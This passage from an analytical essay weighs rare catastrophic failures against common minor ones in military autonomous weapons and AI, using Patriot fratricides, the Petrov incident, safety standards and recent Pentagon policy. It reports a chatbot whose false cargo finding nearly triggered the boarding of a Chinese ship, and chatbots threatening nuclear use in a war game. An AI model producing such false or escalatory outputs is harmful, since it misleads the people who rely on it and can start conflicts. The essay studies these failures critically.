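In that case the army records about 1,000 units of harm instead of the expected 11,000, and may well conclude that minor failures are its main problem. There is also a 26 per cent chance of two or more disasters.

If engineers reduce the disaster rate to 1 in 10 million, disasters cost only 100 units on average, and minor failures outweigh them ten to one. The two are equal at a disaster rate of 1 in a million. In general, disasters dominate when

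*c(disaster) / c(minor) > p(minor) / p(disaster)*

The left side is how many times more damaging a disaster is, and the right side is how many times rarer it is. In the first version of the example, a disaster is 10,000 times more damaging but only 1,000 times rarer. In the second, it is 100,000 times rarer.

Real failures come in many sizes, and the same reasoning applies to each step from one size to the next. In the table, whose figures are also invented, both systems start with 1,000 failures that each cause 1 unit of loss. With each tenfold increase in loss, failures become five times rarer in one system and twenty times rarer in the other.

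| Cost of one failure | Expected total if five times rarer at each step | Expected total if twenty times rarer at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 16,000 | 62.5 |

The worst failures cause about half of the harm in the first system, while the mildest cause about half in the second. Harm from very rare, very destructive events is called *tail risk*, and a system like the first has a "fat" tail. Both systems have the same number of minor failures, so an army can't tell which kind it owns by counting them.

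### Many flights past many batteries

Using a system more often increases minor failures and disasters in the same proportion, so it does not change which accounts for more of the risk. It does make at least one disaster more likely. If one deployment in 100,000 ends in disaster, an army that deploys its system 10,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one, while an army that deploys it a million times should expect about ten.

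The Defense Science Board (2005) used this argument to explain how Patriot came to shoot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, and about 60 Patriot batteries were in the field. If every flight had passed every battery once, there would have been

*41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million*

occasions on which a battery could mistake a friend for an enemy. The board's task force wrote that possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions", so even very unlikely errors could kill someone. This is only a rough count. Many flights never came near most of the batteries, while others may have stayed in view for a long time. The U.S. Army gives a lower number of batteries, 54, but that makes little difference.

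The same two shootdowns look very different depending on what one divides them by.

| Two shootdowns out of | Rate |
|---|---|
| 11 Patriot engagements | 18 per cent |
| 41,000 coalition flights | 1 in 20,500 |
| 2.46 million possible encounters | 1 in 1.2 million |

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the 18 per cent "unacceptable". An engineer might have been proud of an error rate of one in 1.2 million encounters. Both figures describe the same record, and they differ so much because Patriot encountered far more friendly flights than enemy missiles. It engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month, and friendly flights outnumbered them by more than 4,000 to one. If a battery recognised every missile but mislabelled one friendly flight in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be about friendly aircraft. The same error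 rate would have mattered much less in the heavy missile attacks for which engineers had designed the software.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that officials easily misjudge low failure rates. Officials told that a weapon had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friend in each encounter might reasonably consider it safe, but over 2.46 million encounters it would attack friends about 246 times.

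Engineers can lower that number by making errors rarer, or commanders can do so by reducing the opportunities for error. The task force recommended doing both, by repairing the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft and setting up safe corridors for aircraft returning to base.

### When every unit fails together

The calculation so far gives an average. Two fleets can have the same average and very different worst days.

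A force with 1,000 identical drones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of attacking its own side, should expect one such attack a day on average. If the drones fail independently, the chance that ten or more attack their own side on the same day is about one in nine million.

Now suppose all the failures have a common cause, such as a fault that a particular date or radio signal triggers in every drone at once. Each drone still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the average is still one attack a day. But on 999 days out of 1,000 nothing happens, and on the remaining day all 1,000 drones attack their own side.

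The second fleet would also look better in trials. It has about a 69 per cent chance of getting through a year without a failure, while the first fleet has at least one failure on 63 per cent of days. An official who compared the two after a year would probably choose the wrong one.

The fleets would be equally dangerous on average if harm rose in proportion to the number of failures, but in war harm probably rises faster. An air force can go on fighting after it loses one aircraft to its own side, but it might have to stop flying altogether if every battery in the country fired on its aircraft in one morning.

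A single cause can also defeat backups that looked independent. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which in 2011 had backup generators in case it lost power and walls about 30 feet high to keep out the sea. The earthquake cut the power and also raised a wave more than 40 feet high, which flooded 12 of the plant's 13 generators. In software, the common cause is usually just that every unit runs a copy of the same program, as with the F-22s at the date line.

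Scharre thinks people are safer in this respect because, although one soldier may make a terrible mistake, thousands are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. But people provide this protection only if they have some independence from the machine and from each other. Those who all rely on one computer program, or all learn one procedure, can also fail together. The Army had trained Patriot's operators to trust the software, so crews in different batteries would probably have accepted the same false label.

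### How much damage before someone stops it?

Scharre bases his argument on how much harm a weapon that goes wrong could do before a person is able to correct it, which he calls the weapon's *damage potential*. This depends on how destructive each shot is, how quickly the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long a person needs to step in.

For the number of wrong shots, one can write his argument as

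*wrong shots ≤ the smaller of (shots loaded) and (shots per minute × minutes until someone stops it)*

Suppose the imaginary battery holds 16 missiles and can fire six a minute. If a person must approve each shot and notices the mistake after the first, the battery fires one wrong missile. If it fires on its own under a supervisor who needs a minute to understand what is happening, it fires six. If nobody is supervising, it fires all 16. If 60 such batteries all have the same fault, the totals are 60, 360 and 960, even though the fault is equally likely in all three cases.

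Scharre argues that a person in control mainly prevents the second and third wrong shots, rather than the first. He thinks this happened with Patriot in 2003, when people halted the system after each mistake. A version that nobody could stop might have kept firing, because the conditions that made it mistake the Tornado for a missile could easily have recurred. In training, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft.

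He compares four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical. All four could use the same sensor and the same program for recognising a target.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | How long it can search | Wrong targets before a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | A person | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy, a flying munition that looks for radars and crashes into them | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One for each Harpy in the air |
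| Drone that asks before firing (hypothetical) | A person, each time | Hours | One |
| Drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A HARM and a Harpy can each destroy only one target, but the Harpy is riskier because it searches a wide area for more than 30 times as long and so has more chances to come across a friendly or civilian radar. Its operators can stop launching more, but may be unable to recall those already flying.

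A commander can limit the damage a fault does without knowing anything about it. The commander can confine the weapon to an area with no friendly radars, make it shut down after a short time, or give it less ammunition. Since identical weapons may fail together, the commander can also limit how many are in use at once.

Each limit makes the weapon less useful. The Harpy is valuable because its operators don't have to know where the enemy's radars are, and a small search area takes away much of that advantage. A battery with four missiles instead of 16 can do only a quarter of the damage, but it can also stop only a quarter as many attackers.

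Speed weakens human control even where a person is formally in charge. Scharre draws this warning from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. One program had made sales in 20 minutes that would normally take several hours, and other trading programs reacted to it. Researchers still dispute how much the sales and the reactions each contributed. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 these tripped more than 1,000 times. The automated weapons of two hostile states could also react to each other, but no regulator could halt them.

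### When another state reacts

A mistake between hostile states may also cost far more than the direct damage. Suppose that wrongly attacking a foreign ship costs 10 units in itself, and that one time in 1,000 it starts a war costing a million. The war then adds an average of

*0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units*

to the cost of each attack, a hundred times the direct harm. The numbers are invented, but the structure is realistic. Even a small chance of escalation can make up nearly all of the expected cost.

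In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if Petrov had followed his instructions.

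Scharre cites a Chatham House study that lists 13 near misses with nuclear weapons between 1962 and 2002, or about one every three years. None led to nuclear use. At 95 per cent confidence, that record is consistent with a chance of disaster of up to 21 per cent each time. Even that limit may be too low, because if one of the near misses had ended in disaster, there might be nobody left to compile the list.

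Autonomous weapons could add new ways to start a conflict. An army cannot send a Harpy on patrol, because launching one amounts to deciding to attack. It could patrol with an autonomous drone that returns to base, and might want to during a crisis. If that drone attacked a radar that would be a lawful target in war, it could start a war nobody had ordered, even though it had identified the radar correctly.

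Some people also worry about the advice leaders get from AI. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) mentions a preprint from King's College London in which chatbots playing a war game almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons. Making a threat in a game risks little, so this is weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis.

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran, because of a chatbot's mistake. This account follows Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and other summaries of CNN's story.

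An analyst with US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence connected with a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. It looked like any other report, and commanders apparently treated it as one.

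Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the boarding. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage.

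Human review probably worked here because these officials, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, had time and could examine evidence that was separate from the machine's conclusion. But it worked late, and it isn't clear what made them look. If the closer look was a routine step before any boarding, the system of checks did its job, but if someone merely happened to be suspicious, the review succeeded by luck.

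This account rests almost entirely on people CNN did not name. Four of them described the episode, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is an opinion about what China would have done, which nobody can check, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon and the command did not respond to its questions. Some retellings go further than CNN did. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* refers to nuclear arms on board, but the false report was about components.

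We can't calculate how often such mistakes happen from usage figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, because nobody outside knows whether the analyst was using it. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people had used the platform and had sent it tens of millions of prompts within five months, so one known near miss would be a tiny rate if it happened there. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* also leaves the question open.

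The number of near misses is also uncertain. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common standard for catching them. Most prompts are presumably for tasks such as formatting a document, where a mistake does little harm, so the useful figure would be the number of wrong answers per thousand intelligence findings that somebody acts on. Nobody has published that figure.

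The number of prompts still matters because each one is another chance for a serious error. Suppose that people send 70 million prompts a year and that one in ten million produces a false report as serious as this one. That makes seven false reports a year, and if officials catch 19 out of 20, one will get through about every three years. These rates are guesses, but they illustrate how an error too rare for any one user to expect can happen regularly across the organisation.

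### The case for worrying about ordinary errors

Some analysts think people pay too much attention to spectacular failures. Lawrence Lewis of CNA, a research organisation with roots in the US Navy, examined common fears about military AI in *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018). These included fears that it will destroy humanity, that nobody will be accountable for it and that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He concluded that the real risk from these concerns, measured in civilian casualties and fratricide, "is low".

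The first of his two reasons is that many of the fears assume a machine with general intelligence, which he considered a distant prospect. All the military uses he knew of were *narrow*, meaning that each system did one specific task. This part of his argument is now out of date, because a chatbot that reads a manifest, combines it with intercepted signals and drafts the report is hard to call narrow in his sense.

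His second reason, which has held up better, is that a weapon is only one part of a larger process. That process includes planning, testing, training and rules of engagement, each of which gives people a chance to prevent a mistake. If three independent safeguards each miss one mistake in 100, only one mistake in a million gets past all three.

Adding safeguards reduces risk less when their failures are not independent. Scharre counts three safeguards that failed before Patriot shot down the Tornado: the software's labelling, the friendly-identification system and the human operator. If the operator accepts whatever label the software gives, only two of these are independent, and the chance of all of them failing rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

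Lewis also takes some operational risks of autonomy seriously, among them overconfidence in a system, the lack of a person to override it and lost communications, which he says could increase the risk of inadvertent escalation between states. So he and Scharre disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lewis complains that the public debate is about the wrong dangers. He compares it to the oil company BP, whose new chief executive made safety his priority and required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking. Three years later, the company's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. The story could equally support paying more attention to rare, catastrophic failures.

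A stronger objection is that ordinary mistakes, most of them human, already do a great deal of harm. According to CNA (2018), misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Fratricide accounted for 17 per cent of American casualties in the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot killed one American in that period, only a small part of that share, but it has received far more attention than most of the other incidents.

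Ordinary errors are also easier to reduce, because there are enough of them to learn from. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan began studying normal civilian activity in an area before acting there, which left fewer decisions to make under pressure. CNA found that civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the mission. Nobody could run that kind of comparison on a disaster that happens once in 30 years. If spending on ordinary errors is certain to save lives and spending on rare disasters may achieve nothing, a commander could reasonably put ordinary errors first, even when rare disasters account for more of the expected harm.

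### The harm when a defence holds its fire

The calculation must also include what happens if the weapon does nothing. At Dhahran, the battery's failure to fire left 28 soldiers without protection. The two shootdowns of 2003 killed three people. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of Patriot's nine engagements against ballistic missiles in the 2003 war were successful and that the ninth probably was. None of the nine missiles did any damage. The Army counts all nine as intercepted and says that Patriot "undoubtedly saved many lives".

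A rough calculation gives an idea of the trade. Suppose that a more cautious procedure would have prevented both shootdowns, saving three lives, but would have made each of the nine missiles slightly more likely to get through. If a missile that gets through kills 28 people, as at Dhahran, caution costs more lives than it saves once it adds more than

*3 / (9 × 28) ≈ 1.2 per cent*

to each missile's chance of getting through. Dhahran was probably an unusually deadly hit. If a typical missile would kill three people, the figure rises to 11 per cent. The answer thus depends mostly on a number that nobody knew in advance.

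Holding fire also carries a risk of rare but catastrophic failure. Coalition commanders in 2003 feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads, and one such warhead over a crowded base could have killed many more people than Patriot did. Making a weapon more hesitant shifts some of the tail risk from the people it might hit to the people it protects.

### When the probability is a guess

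All these calculations depend on the probability of a disaster, which usually nobody has measured. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the official inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such an accident was. According to his findings, which Scharre quotes, working engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100 and managers at around 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly three centuries and expected to lose only one. It lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger.

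In the invented example, a disagreement that wide determines whether disasters or minor failures cause more loss. Over 100,000 deployments, the expected loss from disasters is 100,000 units if the disaster rate is 1 in 10,000, but only 100 units if it is 1 in 10 million. The expected loss from minor failures is 1,000 units in both cases.

It is tempting to pick the most likely rate and carry on, but that can be badly wrong. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that the rate is 1 in 10 million, and allows a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The expected cost of disasters is then

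*(0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 100,000) = 10,090 units*

Almost all of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the disaster rate is high, which the analyst considers unlikely. Disasters therefore outweigh minor failures ten to one in expected harm, although minor failures would outweigh disasters if the analyst's best guess were correct. Uncertainty about a small probability makes the tail fatter, so not knowing the rate is a reason for more concern about disasters.

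The army would need about three million deployments without a disaster to be confident that expected losses from disasters are smaller than those from minor failures. After only 100,000 such deployments, the disaster rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, and at that rate expected losses from disasters would be thirty times those from minor failures.

When the inputs are guesses, people can choose them to support what they already believed. If the disaster is a war that causes a billion units of loss, it outweighs the minor failures as soon as its chance per deployment exceeds 1 in 100 billion. No test could rule out a chance that small, so anyone can conclude that the rare failure matters more by naming a large enough catastrophe. A manager can reach the opposite conclusion by writing down a small enough probability, like the 1 in 10³¹ that Ashmore found in fault trees.

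It is more useful for the army to calculate the disaster rate at which its decision would change, which is 1 in a million in the first example, and then ask whether anyone has good grounds for believing the true rate is above or below that. If nobody does, limiting the harm a disaster could cause is a better use of effort than arguing about its probability. For example, giving a battery room for only four missiles prevents it from firing 16, no matter how wrong the engineers were about the software.

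Limits of this kind work well against mass fratricide but much less well against escalation, where the harm depends on how another government responds. The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo could have contributed to escalation even though it could not fire a weapon.

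## How good must the software be before it is used?

No one can be certain that a large program is free of faults, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before troops use it. People have proposed several standards for this decision, and the same weapon can pass one and fail another.

Suppose an army at war owns 60 of the imaginary batteries, and a crew approves every shot. The army is considering a learned program that would fire by itself unless a supervisor stopped it. The table shows the true risks of both arrangements, though in reality nobody would know these risks.

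| Expected deaths per year of war | Crew approves each shot | Program fires by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles that get through | 60 | 40 |
| Mistaken shots at single aircraft | 6 | 3 |
| Every battery firing on friendly and civilian aircraft at once | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 66 | 45 |

The 2 in the third row is an average. Each year there is a 1 in 500 chance that one shared fault sets off all the batteries and kills 1,000 people.

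### No worse than a soldier

Under the parity standard, an army may use a machine once extensive tests show that its mistakes are no worse, on average, than those of the human soldiers it would replace. Lin and colleagues, following the roboticist Ronald Arkin, aim slightly higher, for a machine that performs better than people do on the battlefield. They call even this a low standard, because soldiers so often break the laws of war, but an important one to reach. Robots don't get tired or angry, and a robot that records what it sees may discourage the soldiers around it from committing crimes.

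The argument for parity is that rejecting a better machine leads to more deaths. The new program meets this standard because its mistaken shots kill five people a year on average, while the crews' kill six.

Whether the software is good enough to use depends largely on which mistakes one counts. Lin and colleagues focus mainly on unlawful behaviour, but a robot that never takes revenge and often mistakes farmers for gunmen would commit fewer crimes than soldiers do and might still kill more civilians.

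A more serious objection is that an average can hide a greater risk of rare disasters. In 499 years out of 500, the program's mistaken shots kill about three people, and it looks twice as safe as the crews. In the other year, they kill about 1,000. A government might reasonably prefer the crews' six deaths every year to that risk, especially if the disaster would also ground its air force or bring another country into the war.

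The army also can't measure whether the program meets the standard. If *q* is the yearly chance of the disaster, the program is no worse than the crews only when

*3 + 1,000q ≤ 6, so q ≤ 0.003*

By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 1,000 years of war without a disaster.

Even for ordinary mistakes, it is hard to compare a program with human crews. Suppose crews wrongly fire at one friendly aircraft in every 10,000 they encounter. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the program is no worse, the army could require 30,000 encounters without a mistake. A program exactly as good as the crews would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. One that made half as many mistakes would pass 22 per cent of the time, and one that made a tenth as many would pass 74 per cent. This test would therefore reject many programs that are better than the crews, but a more lenient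 one would accept some that are worse.

If the army ran this test in live operations, a program that made half as many mistakes as the crews would still be expected to fire at one or two friendly aircraft before the test ended, so people could die while the army was measuring its error rate. Armies can avoid some of this risk by running the program beside a crew without connecting it to the launcher, and counting its wrong labels. This count is probably the best evidence available before use, but it does not show how an enemy would behave once the program controlled the launcher.

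### Grading the risk

Engineers usually grade hazards one at a time instead of comparing a machine with a person. Engineers who follow MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 safety standard, rate each hazard by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is over the life of the equipment, then look up the combination in a table.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
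| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" includes any accident that could kill someone or cause at least $10 million of damage. The grade determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk, not whether the army may use the weapon. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but the service's head of acquisition must approve a high one.

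The standard treats software separately because engineers can rarely determine how likely a software function is to fail. Instead of probability, they use the degree of control the software has, which ranges from no effect on safety to acting on dangerous equipment when nobody can step in to prevent an accident. They combine this with severity to get a level from 1 to 5, which sets how much work they must do. Level 1 requires them to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests, while level 4 requires only safety tests. If they leave level 1 work unfinished, they must record the risk as high.

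This method is attractive because nobody has to invent a failure rate. It also requires the most work on software that people are least able to correct. The new program would be at level 1, because it could kill people and would fire by itself. But analysing the code of a learned component reveals little about how it will behave. Honest engineers might therefore have to record a high risk, and the army could use the program if a sufficiently senior official signed to accept that risk.

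Two teams can do all the work the standard requires and still produce programs with very different failure rates, so the work done is a poor measure of a program's reliability. The standard may also give too much credit for human control. If a crew has to complete each launch, engineers may be able to put the program in a lower category and do less analysis. But the Patriot crews of 2003 had little basis for rejecting the computer's labels.

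The table also handles tail risk badly. It classes an accident that kills one person and an accident that kills 1,000 as "catastrophic", so the worst outcome in the example gets no extra weight. The "remote" category is wide, running from one in 1,000 down to one in a million in the standard's suggested figures. Engineers can also lower a risk rating by dividing a hazard into parts. A fatal hazard with a probability of 5 in 1,000 is "occasional", so its risk is rated high. If engineers list it as ten hazards of 5 in 10,000, each is "remote" and rated only serious, although the total danger is the same.

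Britain adds a rule that risks must be *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The idea comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. Whoever creates a risk must reduce it further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The remaining risk must also be tolerable.

Suppose engineers could add a lock that stops each battery after two launches until a person resets it. With 16 missiles in each battery, the worst case would fall from 960 launches to 120. If deaths fell in proportion, the disaster would kill 125 people instead of 1,000, and the lock would save an average of

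*875 / 500 = 1.75 lives a year*

If the ministry valued preventing a death at £2 million, preventing 1.75 deaths a year would be worth £3.5 million a year. British courts have not fixed a ratio for "grossly disproportionate", but if it were ten to one, the ministry would have to install any lock costing less than £35 million a year. Under ALARP, then, the program isn't ready until it has the lock, unless pauses to reset it would let through missiles that killed more than 1.75 people a year.

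This calculation depends on the estimate of 1 in 500. If the engineers estimated 1 in 50,000 instead, the limit on the cost would fall from £35 million to £350,000, and they could probably leave the lock out. ALARP encourages people to keep looking for improvements, but they still have to guess the probability of a disaster.

### Ruling some uses out

If nobody can show that an intolerable outcome is sufficiently unlikely, a government can forbid the use that makes it possible, or limit the weapon so that the outcome cannot occur, rather than rely on the guess. Under this approach, the army should reject the new program in its present form, even though it would save 21 lives a year on average. The army could still let the program recommend targets to a crew.

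Advocates of restriction disagree about where to draw the line. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants national laws and an international treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Anthropic's objection is narrower. In early 2026 the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercion.

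Anthropic's reason is that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for such weapons. Later models might be, though someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill would object even to a perfect one. The Vals AI tests, in which models marked a school as a target, support Anthropic's claim about current models. But Anthropic seems not to have published what failure rate it would accept, so it is hard to tell how close any model is to being reliable enough.

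ARI, an American policy group, wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. ARI also wants makers to document a system's training data and the known ways it can fail before the Pentagon buys it, while the design is still fairly easy to change.

Five seconds would prevent a machine from attacking before anyone noticed, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still fired. The exemption is hard to avoid because a Scud travels more than eight kilometres in five seconds. The exemption would probably cover the imaginary battery, as well as Patriot and the other air-defence systems whose accidents investigators have studied most closely.

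The main objection to restriction is that holding fire can also have an intolerable outcome, such as a chemical warhead landing on a crowded base. A government that rules out every option with a terrible worst case may have no options left, and would then have to return to comparing probabilities. Restriction is easier to defend where holding back is fairly safe. For example, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A state whose submarines can survive a first strike loses little by having people make that decision.

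Restrictions on use also last only as long as the people in authority keep them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can find and track targets by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. This limit is partly a choice about how to operate the drone, so a commander or a ministry could presumably remove it without building a new weapon.

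A treaty would be harder to undo, but states are far from agreeing on one. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter article based on press reports, describes talks in Geneva in November 2026. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The meeting dropped the word "negotiate" and agreed to "elaborate" an accord by 2028.

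### Waiting also kills

In the example, the army loses 66 people a year while it waits and would lose 45 with the program. Each month of delay therefore costs

*(66 − 45) / 12 = 1.75 lives*

A year of extra testing costs 21. Even if that year were certain to uncover the fault behind the disaster, removing it would save only two lives a year on average, so the delay would take more than ten years of war to repay. The program also remains better overall as long as

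*43 + 1,000q < 66, so q < 0.023*

which allows the disaster to be nearly eight times as likely as parity does. Parity counts only the people the weapon kills by mistake, while the argument for speed also counts the people it fails to protect. Dhahran supports this argument, since the corrected Patriot software arrived the day after the Scud.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) applies the argument to military AI in general. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. If Hegseth means this, he accepts a greater risk of unintended behaviour in return for speed. But he doesn't define the word, and it could also mean agreement between the department's offices.

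The rest of his memo makes his priorities clearer. He wants to eliminate "blockers", among which he lists test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The last phrase suggests that he considers some testing rules to be obstacles, though the list could also be read as a plan to speed up tests that are stuck in a queue. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. That gives testers little chance to discover which cases matter, even if they run many copies of a model at once.

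The argument for speed depends on the new system being better, which the tests are meant to establish. If the program let through as many missiles as the crews, the army would save one life a year on average and take on the risk of the disaster. The argument also depends on being at war, because in peacetime no missiles arrive and nobody dies from a delay. Hegseth tells officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". Seven weeks after he signed the memo, the United States was at war with Iran, which makes his urgency easier to understand.

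But his ranking covers all military AI. The strategy includes weapons, planning tools and the GenAI.mil platform for three million staff. Delaying a missile defence system can lead directly to deaths, unlike delaying a tool for drafting intelligence reports. Yet the false report about the Chinese ship shows that such a tool can still do harm.

Hegseth also wants projects in which "failure accelerates learning". This works for failures that are frequent and do little harm, such as a drone losing its radio link. A failure that happens once in 500 years is too rare to learn from quickly, and the first one would kill 1,000 people.

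A later memo, on defences against drones, weighs the two risks more evenly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, tells commanders to consider the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. When tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials issue temporary or conditional approval and finish the paperwork later. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* adds that the memo does not authorise anyone to compromise public safety.

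Reusing a review makes sense if "the same use" includes the same operational profile, but officials who are unsure will find it easier to approve a request than to refuse or delay it. An official who refuses has to give a signed explanation, and if an official hasn't answered after 30 days, the applicant tells the Secretary's office. Neither account mentions a similar explanation for approvals.

### What the rules require

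The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and weapons robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences, but it sets no maximum failure rate.

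The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review such a weapon before development and again before use, unless it qualifies for an exemption or a waiver. The directive does not ban these weapons, although many people believe it does. It also does not require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this second point about the original version. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to make the process clearer, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and to grant few waivers.

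One exemption covers weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against very fast or massed attacks while a person supervises. The imaginary battery, with its new program, would apparently qualify, so it would still need testing but not the senior review. The exemption reflects the argument that such defences must act quickly to be of any use. It also means the strictest procedure does not apply to the kind of weapon with the best-documented record of shooting down friendly aircraft.

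The directive also covers only weapon systems, not every computer that influences an attack. The chatbot that misread the ship's cargo, for example, did not select or fire at anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would bring more decision-support software under the rules.

In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. No revised text seems to be public yet. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and robust, and defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance even "outside intended operating conditions". This is demanding, since many of the accidents described earlier began outside those conditions,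 but the memorandum does not specify what level of performance is enough.

Military doctrine may be moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting manual approved in April. The manual suggests that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

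The draft Senate bill would write the directive's review process into law. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive it, because the Board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require weapons to record how they select targets, let people intervene, and meet set criteria for testing. A central register would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If units reported honestly, the register would provide some of the data that researchers on military accidents have lacked. The committee finished its draft in June, and the full Congress still has to agree on it.

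The bill would give much of the checking to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of major weapons under realistic conditions and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. By law, a major weapon must complete these tests before entering full production. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support, arguing that the services already did much of the same work. The Arms Control Association reports that the latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Removing duplicated work could make sense, but it is hard to see how a much smaller office would take on the bill's additional testing.

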